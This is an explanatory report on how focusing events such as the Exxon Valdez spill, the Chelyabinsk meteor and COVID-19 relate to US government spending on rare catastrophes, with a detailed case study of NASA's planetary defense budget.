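# Focusing events and government budgets for catastrophic risks: asteroids, bioterrorism, pandemics and AI

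## What is a focusing event, and how does money reach a government program?

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event, harmful or at least alarming, that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Political scientists use the term to explain why governments take up a problem when they do, after leaving it alone for years. Spending on rare catastrophes seems to need this kind of explanation, because US spending on watching for asteroids and preparing for epidemics jumped at particular moments, even though the case for both hardly changed over several decades.

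Government funding for catastrophic risks is often said to follow a shock. Possible examples include the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, whose fragments struck Jupiter in 1994, the anthrax letters of 2001, the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, and the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people expect public money for AI safety to arrive the same way, after a "warning shot", meaning an incident short of catastrophe that persuades people that a catastrophe is possible. Testing this account requires a definition of "focusing event" strict enough to exclude some events, and some knowledge of when and how the US government decides what to spend.

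### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. It covered crises and disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Such a symbol has no date, so nobody can compare budgets before and after it. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, used a narrower definition. Birkland's conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) proposes dropping symbols and personal experiences from the term.

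Under the 1997 definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. That harm falls, or threatens to fall, mainly on an identifiable place or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls Birkland's study the gold standard among students of disaster policy, though Birkland is one of the paper's four authors.

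The Exxon Valdez oil spill meets every part of the definition. Just after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The event was sudden, because nobody had any warning. (A hurricane, which gives a few days' notice, also counts as sudden; an epidemic that builds over weeks is more doubtful.) It was rare, since no larger spill occurred in US waters until 2010. It did obvious harm to wildlife and fisheries, and the harm fell on one stretch of coast and the people who made their living there. Congress and voters saw the same television pictures at the same time. Birkland thinks live broadcasting explains part of the spill's influence, and wonders whether the same accident twenty years earlier would have mattered as much.

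An event that injures nobody can still be a focusing event if it shows what harm a similar event could do in the future, which is why a comet hitting another planet is a candidate. The "community of interest" in the definition can also be spread across many places. After a plane crash, for example, people who fly are such a community.

Birkland calls an event that fits the description a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw. Researchers have to watch what follows, and Birkland looked for effects in the two years after an event. Many disasters have little effect. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States draw a great deal of public attention but seldom change policy. They also cite research suggesting that openings for change rarely come from a single event and tend to come from repeated experience of the same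 problem.

Whether COVID-19 counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic was rare and harmful, but neither sudden nor confined to one area, and that US health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public did. They conclude that it falls outside the classic definition, even though it took over the agenda in Congress. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* instead treats the pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event on a global scale. Nobody in this dispute doubts that the pandemic drew attention. One clear advantage of the stricter definition is that it describes the event without reference to its consequences. If "focusing event" meant any event that drew attention and money, the claim that focusing events bring money would be true by definition, and no budget figure could count against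 it.

### Problems, proposals and politics

A new program needs more than attention, and Kingdon's multiple streams framework covers the other things it needs. Kingdon developed the framework from interviews with people who worked on US health and transportation policy, and borrowed from the "garbage can" model of organizations that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems and solutions often exist independently and come together unpredictably.

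Kingdon described three parallel streams of activity. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to deal with. Officials notice a problem through indicators such as disease counts, through feedback on existing programs, or through a focusing event. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone is asking for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and how elected officials perceive the national mood.

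A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Somebody still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time and money into a proposal and push for it when a window opens. Bills on oil-spill liability, for example, had sat in Congress for years when the tanker hit the reef. The spill ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

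A proposal usually has to exist before the shock. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* notes that solutions in Kingdon's account took a long time to "soften", or change enough for many of the people involved to accept them. (Later studies of smaller political systems found shortcuts, such as importing a policy with a good reputation elsewhere.) The window for action also closes quickly. Birkland describes advocates trying to attach their proposal to the event at once, while opponents try to slow things down until people begin to think about the cost. An agency may therefore gain more from having a costed plan ready before the disaster than from starting to write a good argument the week after.

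The model has weaknesses that matter here. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 articles that applied or tested it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. Such loose terms make it easy to say, after any program gets money, that a window must have been open. Kingdon also built the model to explain how an issue gets onto the agenda, not how much Congress spends on it, though Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, describe how researchers have since extended it to later stages of policymaking. According to Birkland's 2019 paper, events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they do not create new policies by themselves and may not lead to any change.

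### From an agency's proposal to money it can spend

In the US, agency staff first work out how much they want to spend and on what, then send a proposal to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's examiners review it, senior officials and the president settle the amounts, and OMB tells the agency the result, a step that officials call "passback". These amounts become the president's budget request to Congress. The request has no legal force, but it is usually the starting point for bargaining. An agency that asked for much more after a shock, but was refused at passback, will appear in the published request to have asked for little.

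Congress then acts through two kinds of law. An authorization creates a program or gives an agency a duty, and an appropriation supplies the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* explains that an authorization provides no funding by itself, and that congressional rules encourage members to consider the two separately.

Suppose Congress orders an agency to find every hazard of a certain kind within fifteen years and authorizes $40 million a year for the search. The authorization does not itself provide the money, though newspapers may report it as a $40 million program. Other committees write the appropriations bills, and they can provide $40 million, $4 million or nothing. If they provide nothing, the agency still has a legal duty and a deadline, but it can do the search only by taking money from its other work.

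Congress also funds programs whose authorizations have expired. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that $461 billion in appropriations for 2022 was associated with 422 expired authorizations. Neither a current authorization nor an expired one reliably shows whether a program is funded, so anyone who wants to know whether a shock changed funding has to look at appropriations.

Most programs get their money from regular appropriations, which Congress passes for each fiscal year. The fiscal year (FY) runs from October to September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. The amount a program gets through regular appropriations is its base budget, which is the starting point for the next year's bargaining. If Congress has not finished by October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding, usually at about the previous year's level. Continuing resolutions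 tend to delay anything new.

A supplemental appropriation provides money outside the yearly cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes it as additional funding during a fiscal year, typically for urgent, unanticipated needs such as a natural disaster. Congress can pass one very quickly. In March 2020, the first coronavirus supplemental went from bill to law in two days. A supplemental is usually a single payment. If a program with a base budget of $100 million receives a $500 million supplemental, it has $600 million to spend, but bargaining for the following year is likely to start from $100 million again.

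The regular cycle is much slower. Dominick Fiorentino, in *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*, puts the start of work at about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. For FY2028 the usual calendar looks like this:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| From about April 2026 | Agencies begin preparing their proposals |
| September 2026 | Agencies submit them to OMB |
| October–November 2026 | OMB reviews the proposals |
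| November–December 2026 | The president decides; passback and appeals |
| First Monday in February 2027 | The president's request is due in Congress |
| April 15, 2027 | Target date for Congress's overall spending plan, the budget resolution |
| Spring to fall 2027 | Congress works on the appropriations bills |
| October 1, 2027 | FY2028 begins |

In practice, the early steps of the budget cycle happen fairly close to schedule, but Presidents and Congress often miss the later deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timetable* gives September 12, 2011 as the deadline for agencies' FY2013 submissions, more than a year before that fiscal year began.

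Budget cycles are so long that they overlap, so the month in which a shock arrives greatly affects how soon money can follow. If a disaster struck in January 2027, the FY2028 request would already be almost ready to print. The first proposal an agency could build around the disaster from the start would be the one for FY2029, due at OMB in September 2027. That money would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, 21 months after the event. Congress could provide money in about nine months by adding it to the FY2028 bills on its own initiative, or sooner through a supplemental. These lead times also help identify coincidences. If a larger request reaches Congress two weeks after a disaster, officials almost certainly settled on it before the disaster.

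### Four tests for each case

The simplest way to judge a shock's effect is to compare spending before and after it, but that comparison easily misleads. Four tests guard against the most common mistakes. They can show when the claim that an event caused an increase is weak, but they cannot prove the claim, because nobody can observe the budget that would have existed without the event.

A budget increase after a disaster may continue an earlier trend. If a program's budget grew by $10 million a year for three years, and by another $10 million after a disaster, those figures are not evidence that the disaster mattered. The trend may come from a report, a persistent member of Congress or an agency's long-term plan. The disaster may still have protected the increase from cuts, but that is a smaller claim and needs separate evidence.

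*Did the next request or appropriation change, and what reason did officials give for it in the budget documents?* "Next" means the first one that the event could have influenced, given the budget calendar. Requests and appropriations need to be checked separately, because a president may ask for money that Congress refuses, or Congress may add money that nobody requested. The stated reasons are useful but somewhat suspect, because an agency that has wanted a telescope or a laboratory for ten years has a strong incentive to mention last year's disaster when it asks again. An omission is more informative, because officials who ask for more money without ever mentioning a recent, famous event were probably not much influenced by it.

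After a shock, governments hold hearings, set up offices, publish strategies and pass authorizations, and any of these can matter without changing the budget. Spending can also change without a change in policy. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, since many laws passed after a disaster just send more money to existing institutions without any review of how well existing policy works. An increase in spending is therefore evidence about priorities, but not much evidence about whether the country became safer.

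*Was the money still there five years later, after inflation?* Birkland's two-year span suits the study of attention, which can fade quickly. But stockpiles expire and surveys of the sky take many years, so an increase that lasts two budgets may buy very little protection against rare events. Other delays, including those caused by what voters reward, can also push spending well past the first two years. At 3 percent annual inflation, a program that received $100 million after a shock needs about $116 million five years later to buy the same things. If it still receives $100 million, it has lost roughly a seventh of its purchasing power.

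## Why would a government pay after a disaster but not before one?

From 1985 to 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them, in 2008 dollars. This was probably poor value, because flood defenses and emergency planning appear to save more than they cost. Explanations include what voters reward, how hard it is to see a disaster that was prevented, how people judge risk, and politicians' limited attention. Waiting for a disaster may also sometimes be sensible.

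### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters give presidents a reason to prefer relief to preparedness. For nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, they combined results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and other natural events. They sorted federal programs by purpose, counting payments to farmers for lost crops as relief, for example, and flood-control projects as preparedness.

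They then estimated how the vote for the president's party varied with damage and with both kinds of spending over the three years before each election. Some counties always favor one party, and some years are bad for incumbents everywhere, so they gave each county and each election its own baseline. They also controlled for the party's previous result in the county. In effect, they compared a county's vote after it received more money than usual with its vote after it received less.

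Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief. They measured spending as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person and estimated a coefficient of 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, for the president's party. Nationally, they estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Only payments to individuals seemed to earn votes, while money for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect.

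Voters did not measurably reward preparedness spending. Its coefficient was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the top of its 95 percent range was only about 0.07, so a reward close to the one for relief spending is very unlikely. Healy and Malhotra's preliminary analysis of Senate elections also found an effect near zero, but those estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

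To estimate the value of preparedness, they compared the damage in each county with the preparedness money spent there over the previous two election cycles. A 1 percent increase in that spending, about $6.7 million nationally, was associated with 0.105 percent less damage in the following cycle, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar spent. Preparedness also reduces damage in later cycles. Assuming that this protection depreciates by 6 percent a year and that the interest rate is 4 percent, the total benefit was about $15 per dollar.

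These figures are very uncertain. The one-cycle estimate has a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13, based on its standard error. It is also an average over past projects, and if governments tend to choose the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will buy less than that average.

Healy and Malhotra also found that when damage in a county rose by 1 percent, relief spending rose by about 0.07 percent, but preparedness spending did not detectably change. They suspect that only very prominent disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina in 2005, can shift spending toward preparedness.

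Election results cannot show whether voters dislike preparedness or simply never hear about it. In 2021, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024) asked 2,932 American adults which kind of spending the government should put first. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A smaller survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

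The same respondents judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to spend more. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

People can easily approve of prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums that state legislatures had put on the ballot and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums put on the ballot by state legislatures in a similar period. With only 11 cases, that difference amounts to less than one referendum, but the high pass rate counts against the idea that voters refuse to pay in advance.

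The two studies are compatible because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, while nobody had told the voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties. Officials may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, reports that voters want more spending on both prevention and relief, but legislators remain more willing to pay for relief. A politician who underestimates support for prevention has little reason to publicize spending on it, so voters still hear little about it.

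### Disasters that never happened

Disaster relief is easier for voters to notice than prevention. If a city strengthens a levee and it holds in a storm ten years later, residents don't see the flood it prevented, and the mayor who paid for the work may have left office years earlier. A family that receives a check after a flood knows what the government did for it.

This is a plausible reason for voters' indifference, but the direct evidence is thin. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term did not earn votes, which suggests that voters were not simply crediting the wrong president. Larger projects earned no reward either, although they should have been easier to notice. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether publicity would have helped.

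Results from Project Impact hint that voters might reward a government for preparing for disasters. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, saw a change in vote share that was 1.9 points more favorable in those communities' counties than elsewhere. But FEMA chose the communities, so their counties may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Observers credited the program with limiting the damage there.

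### Judging risk by what comes easily to mind

People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily recall or imagine an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It would explain why a disaster raises support for protection even when the danger has not changed, and why that support declines as memories fade.

New Orleans after Katrina seems to fit. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, and repairs may have reassured some residents, so the drop exaggerates how much people forgot. Something similar happened after Hurricane Betsy hit the city in 1965. The storm led to a larger federal levee program, but its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and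 the work was still unfinished when Katrina arrived.

Personal experience of disasters, however, may not increase support for preparedness. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who had lived through a disaster in the previous ten years, or who lived in places with a record of extreme weather, did not allocate systematically more to preparedness. Facts about the policy did change opinions. In one experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent about $20 million in flood damage, at a randomly chosen cost of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. The cost affected support similarly among supporters of both parties.

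This result weakens the claim that people learn to prepare by living through a disaster. It does less to weaken the claim that a famous disaster briefly worries a whole country. If everyone watches the same flood on television, people near the water and people far from it may become worried together, and comparing the two groups will not show the change.

### Limited attention and sudden jumps

Even politicians who expect no reward from voters can consider only a few problems seriously at once. Congress and the White House therefore leave most programs to routine bargaining over last year's amount. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) builds this scarcity of attention into a general model. Warnings accumulate while leaders are busy with other problems, and spending barely changes. When leaders turn to the neglected problem, they have years of inaction to correct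 and may make a very large change at once.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call the resulting pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods of small adjustments with occasional large jumps. It shows up in the distribution of yearly budget changes, which is found by calculating the percentage change in every category of federal spending each year and counting how often each size of change occurs. If budgets responded smoothly to many separate pieces of news, the counts should form something like a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no enormous ones.

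Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, calculated almost 4,000 yearly changes across about 60 budget categories from 1947 to 2008. Most fell between a 5 percent cut and a 15 percent increase, forming a tall, narrow peak. But extreme changes, including increases of more than 150 percent, were far more common than they would be in a bell curve. Large cuts were less common than large increases. Statisticians say such a distribution has high kurtosis, or "fat tails". Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate over how best to measure kurtosis.

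The fat tails show that budgets jump, but not that disasters cause the jumps, because the count leaves out when and why each change happened. They can also make large percentage increases look more important than they are. A $2 million program that grows to $6 million has tripled but is still small. Slow growth can matter more than a jump. A budget that rises 10 percent a year stays inside the central peak every year, yet after ten years it is about 2.6 times its original size.

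Baumgartner's explanation is more useful than the distribution for understanding the link to disasters. Existing policy has an advantage because its defenders can point out that it has worked so far and that change is risky. A shock can remove that advantage by making the policy's failure obvious. Even then, Baumgartner, like Kingdon, expects little change unless an alternative is ready. Some shocks leave spending permanently higher. After the Civil War, federal spending settled at $100 to $200 per person in 2010 dollars, more than five times its level two generations earlier. No war since 1947 has raised total federal spending in the same way.

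### Who is ready to use the attention

Attention after a disaster can go to victims, to prevention, or to an argument about who was at fault. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why some events changed the political agenda more than others. His model, as described in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, links the attention a disaster receives to media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the event, the number of groups that join the discussion, and their attitudes toward existing policy. The model explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes, because earthquakes involved more politics.

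In congressional testimony on earthquakes, witnesses who were not discussing a particular earthquake talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to study earthquakes and reduce the damage they do. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. Scientists and engineers had organized around earthquake safety, and they had a program to defend and improvements to ask for. Hurricanes caused damage far more often but had no comparable group, so a storm mostly led to requests for aid.

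Even with organized advocates, earthquake witnesses too talked mainly about relief when they discussed a particular earthquake. The advocates' advantage was that they kept prevention in front of Congress between disasters, so they had something ready when a disaster drew attention.

Oil spills and nuclear accidents drew organized groups on both sides. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups could point to oil on beaches and dead birds, and the industry had little reply. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 produced no such pictures. Critics of nuclear power called the accident proof of danger, while supporters noted that the containment building had kept in most of the radioactive material. An organized group probably gains most from an event whose harm nobody can dispute. However, Birkland compared attention and agendas, so the comparison is better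 evidence of which hazards Congress discusses than of how much it spends on them.

### When waiting is rational

Officials who do not know how often a danger occurs may reasonably spend little at first and more after it strikes, because a disaster is evidence of the risk. The explanations above all treat waiting as a failure.

Suppose a city cannot tell whether a certain kind of flood comes on average once in 20 years or once in 200, and considers the two equally likely. It estimates the chance of a flood in any year as the average of 5 percent and 0.5 percent, or 2.75 percent. If protection would prevent $1 billion in damage per flood, it is worth $27.5 million a year. If it costs $35 million a year, the city should not buy it.

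Then a flood comes. A flood is ten times as likely if the higher rate is correct, so the odds in favor of that rate move from even to 10 to 1. The estimated yearly chance of a flood rises to about 4.6 percent, which makes the protection worth about $46 million a year. The city is now right to pay for it, even though it was also right not to pay before the flood.

The result changes if specialists already know the rate well. If sediment records show 25 such floods in 500 years, the estimate is 5 percent a year, and one more flood raises it to about 5.2 percent. The protection was worth buying all along, and specialists have learned almost nothing from the flood about how often floods occur. They could still learn other things from it, such as that levees fail at lower water levels than engineers had assumed.

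Healy and Malhotra treat California's 2006 flood-control bonds as a case in which a disaster made a known danger vivid. In January 2005, experts were already calling the flood danger in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana that August and revealed little about how often Californian rivers flood. But supporters of the bonds cited Katrina in their ballot argument, and in November 2006, 64 percent of voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control.

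A disaster may still teach voters about a risk that experts already understood. Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that professionals know of the earthquake threat outside California, while the public is much less aware of it. But when a government employs the people who write hazard reports, voters, attention or competing priorities explain its delay better than a lack of information does.

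Learning and vividness also differ in how quickly they predict support will fall after a disaster. In the city with the uncertain flood rate, two years without a flood should lower the odds from 10:1 to about 9:1, which is little reason to cut the budget. If support collapses within two years, and nobody has fixed the problem or revised the estimate of the risk, fading memory is a more likely cause than learning.

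Waiting for a disaster before paying for protection makes sense only if a country can survive the first event and still has time to act before the next one. It is a poor strategy when the first event could be the worst or when work on protection has to begin decades ahead. In such cases, even officials who are quite unsure of the odds may do better to pay early.

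## Did Shoemaker-Levy 9 and Chelyabinsk raise spending on planetary defense?

Neither event led quickly to more spending on planetary defense, the work of finding, tracking and, if needed, deflecting asteroids and comets that could hit Earth. Fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994, but NASA did not start a regular search for dangerous asteroids until 1998, and then spent only about $4 million a year on it. A meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in February 2013, and a request to double the search budget appeared eight weeks later, but officials had probably settled the figure before the explosion. Spending rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, mostly because of plans to send astronauts to an asteroid and, later, the cost of building two spacecraft.

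### From a near miss to a small survey

In March 1989 the asteroid 4581 Asclepius passed Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterward. The next year the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, published a paper on the danger of asteroid impacts, and Congress ordered NASA to study the threat. *US space policy and planetary defense*, a 2014 history in The Space Review, reports that NASA gave Congress *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992, which proposed an international search led by the United States, and that in March 1993 a House committee held the first public hearing on asteroids that could hit Earth.

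Specialists therefore had a proposal ready more than a year before the comet hit Jupiter. Astronomers discovered Shoemaker-Levy 9 in the same month as the hearing, and worked out within about two months that it would probably hit the planet. Birkland defines focusing events as sudden, so a collision with a year's notice is a doubtful example. It did show what a similar collision could do to Earth. Jupiter's gravity had torn the comet into 21 pieces, some of them up to two kilometers across, and millions of people saw pictures of the impacts, which raised clouds of debris thousands of miles wide.

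Late in 1994, within months of the Shoemaker-Levy 9 impacts, the House passed a bill that told NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid larger than 1 kilometer whose orbit crosses Earth's. The bill provided no money and never became law. It would have required NASA to do the work only "to the extent practicable" and to send Congress a plan by February 1995 with estimated costs for FY1996 to FY2000.

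NASA convened a second group of experts anyway, led by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, and presented the results to Congress in 1995. Shoemaker asked Congress for more money in early 1997, and the House supported a faster search in another authorization bill. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometer within a decade. (Near-Earth objects, or NEOs, are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's.) For the next twelve years NASA spent $3 million to $5 million a year on the search.

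These dates don't fit a quick response to the comet. FY1996 was the first budget that NASA could have planned around it from the start, and the regular search began two years later. By then Congress had received two expert reports, and the House had asked for a survey twice. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, also came out in 1998. The comet may well have kept the House interested, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the work that began in 1990.

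According to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, NASA took 12 years to find 90 percent of the kilometer-size asteroids, which could devastate the whole planet. At about $4 million a year, that search cost roughly $50 million. If the comet did speed up the search, it may have had a large effect on safety with almost no effect on the federal budget.

### A duty without money

In December 2004 astronomers briefly estimated that the newly discovered asteroid Apophis had a nearly 3 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2029. More observations soon ruled out that impact. A year later Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act as part of a NASA authorization. The act gave NASA 15 years to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. Objects of that size could destroy a city or a region, though they could not end civilization. They are far more numerous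 and harder to see than kilometer-size ones.

The act authorized the search but supplied no money for it. Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for space exploration and planetary defense, describes the result in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). For five years after the act, the search received less than $4 million a year, about 0.02 percent of NASA's budget and less than headquarters spent on employee travel. By January 2019, astronomers had found only 40 percent of the objects the act covered, and NASA had no chance of meeting the 2020 deadline.

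The act did lead to a cost estimate. In an appropriations law for 2008, Congress ordered a study from the National Research Council (NRC), which advises the government on science. The NRC reported in 2010 that NASA's funding was far too low for the goal. The Space Review's *Skyfall* quotes two members of Congress, Rush Holt and Donna Edwards, as saying that the NRC thought NASA would need $50 million a year to reach the goal by 2030, a decade after the deadline.

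### Two increases and a plan to visit an asteroid

Dreier compiled NASA's requests and the amounts it actually received. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | White House proposes sending astronauts beyond the Moon, including to asteroids |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | Chelyabinsk meteor (February 2013) |
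| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA proposes moving an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | First request that NASA prepared entirely after the meteor |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Congress adds more |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA requests money for the deflection test itself |

The first large increase appeared in the FY2011 request, which the White House published in February 2010, three years before Chelyabinsk. In the preceding months, the NRC had published its report, and a presidential committee had called NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon "unsustainable". The committee suggested a "flexible path" that could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid.

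In the FY2011 budget request, President Obama proposed canceling the Moon program and increasing funding for the asteroid search fivefold. NASA's budget justification cited the NRC report, but it also described asteroids as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010, Obama directed NASA in his space policy to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

The asteroid search received only $7.8 million in FY2011, probably because Congress funded the government that year through a continuing resolution. Funding for the search rose to $20.4 million in FY2012.

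The second increase, in the FY2014 request, doubled the budget again. NASA was now proposing the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA first had to find an asteroid of the right size on a convenient orbit, and it wrote in its budget justification that the search "will support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid".

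Dreier infers from these passages that human spaceflight drove both increases. But the stated reason may not have been the real one, and the NRC report is a credible alternative explanation for the first increase, because it gave NASA an independent estimate of how much more money it needed. Both explanations can be right, since the estimate was more likely to lead to funding when the search also helped a program that the White House cared about. A shock cannot explain the first increase, because no asteroid had caused comparable alarm since Apophis five years earlier.

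### Was the FY2014 figure already settled?

On the morning of February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters across broke apart over the southern Ural Mountains with the energy of roughly 450 to 500 kilotons of TNT. A few minutes later the blast wave reached Chelyabinsk, a city of 1.1 million people. It shattered thousands of windows and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly by flying glass, but killed no one.

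The Chelyabinsk meteor fits the classic definition of a focusing event much better than Shoemaker-Levy 9 does. It came without warning because the asteroid approached from the daytime side of Earth, where telescopes could not see it. It did harm and showed that a larger object could do much more. Officials and the public learned of it at the same time, through hundreds of videos. One weakness is that the harm fell on a Russian city that few American voters had heard of.

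The White House published its FY2014 request on April 10, eight weeks after the Chelyabinsk meteor. The Space Review treats the doubled asteroid search budget as a sign of greater awareness after the meteor. Dreier thinks the meteor is unlikely to have caused the increase, arguing that the White House had already finalized the figure when it struck, but cites no dated document.

The usual budget calendar supports Dreier. NASA would have submitted its FY2014 proposal in September 2012 and received the White House's decisions by about the end of the year. But this request was two months late, so officials could still have changed a $20 million item in the several weeks after the explosion. A response to the meteor is therefore improbable but not impossible.

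The increase probably would have appeared without the meteor. The Space Review reports that the White House's request projected spending of $40.5 million in FY2014, then a return to $20.5 million a year from FY2015 onward. If the meteor had convinced officials of a lasting danger, they would have had little reason to halve the budget a year after doubling it. A brief increase in searching makes more sense if NASA wanted to find a target for the redirect mission.

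In Congress, Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Science Committee, called for continued investment in finding asteroids, and Dana Rohrabacher, its vice chairman, called the Chelyabinsk explosion a "wake-up call". *Skyfall*, published within days of the meteor, expressed doubt that the appropriations committees would provide the money. Russian officials put the damage to buildings at about $33 million, while Congress had just approved $51 billion after Hurricane Sandy. Large automatic budget cuts were due to begin two weeks after the meteor.

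Congress added nothing to the president's requests for the asteroid search in the eleven months after the Chelyabinsk explosion. When it finished the FY2013 appropriations in March 2013, it provided the $20.5 million that the president had requested before the meteor. In January 2014 it again provided the requested amount, $40.5 million.

The best evidence for an effect is NASA's FY2015 request, which the agency had time to prepare entirely after the meteor. NASA asked for $40 million, almost twice the $20.5 million that the White House had projected, though no increase over FY2014. The meteor may have helped preserve an earlier increase that it had not caused. But the redirect mission had not been canceled, and it gave NASA the same reason to keep searching as it had the year before.

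SpaceNews (2019) notes that the additional money for the asteroid search continued after NASA dropped the redirect mission in 2017. Fear of another Chelyabinsk may have contributed, as may the NRC's estimate of $50 million, which the FY2016 request matched. Budget inertia alone may have been enough, because by FY2017 the search had received at least $40 million for three years in a row.

The meteor was also an awkward argument for NASA's existing program. The 2005 act covered objects of at least 140 meters, and Rohrabacher pointed out that NASA was not looking for objects as small as the one over Chelyabinsk. More money for the existing survey would have improved protection against much larger impacts but done little to prevent another event like Chelyabinsk.

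### What changed after the meteor

Governments did change how they organized and planned for asteroids. In June 2013 NASA issued a "Grand Challenge" asking the public for ideas on finding and deflecting asteroids. In October the UN General Assembly authorized an International Asteroid Warning Network to share information. Space agencies also formed a group to plan deflection missions, and the group held its first policy discussions in February 2014.

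The meteor also drew the US nuclear weapons laboratories into planetary defense. Physics Today's *Effort in asteroid defense under way despite funding constraints* (2017) describes how the directors of Russian laboratories asked their American counterparts for help. Some National Security Council staff suspected that the laboratories wanted an excuse to resume nuclear testing. An agreement that put NASA in charge satisfied the skeptics, and the American work continued after cooperation with Russia ended in 2014. Scientists at the laboratories modeled how a spacecraft or a nuclear explosion might push an asteroid off course.

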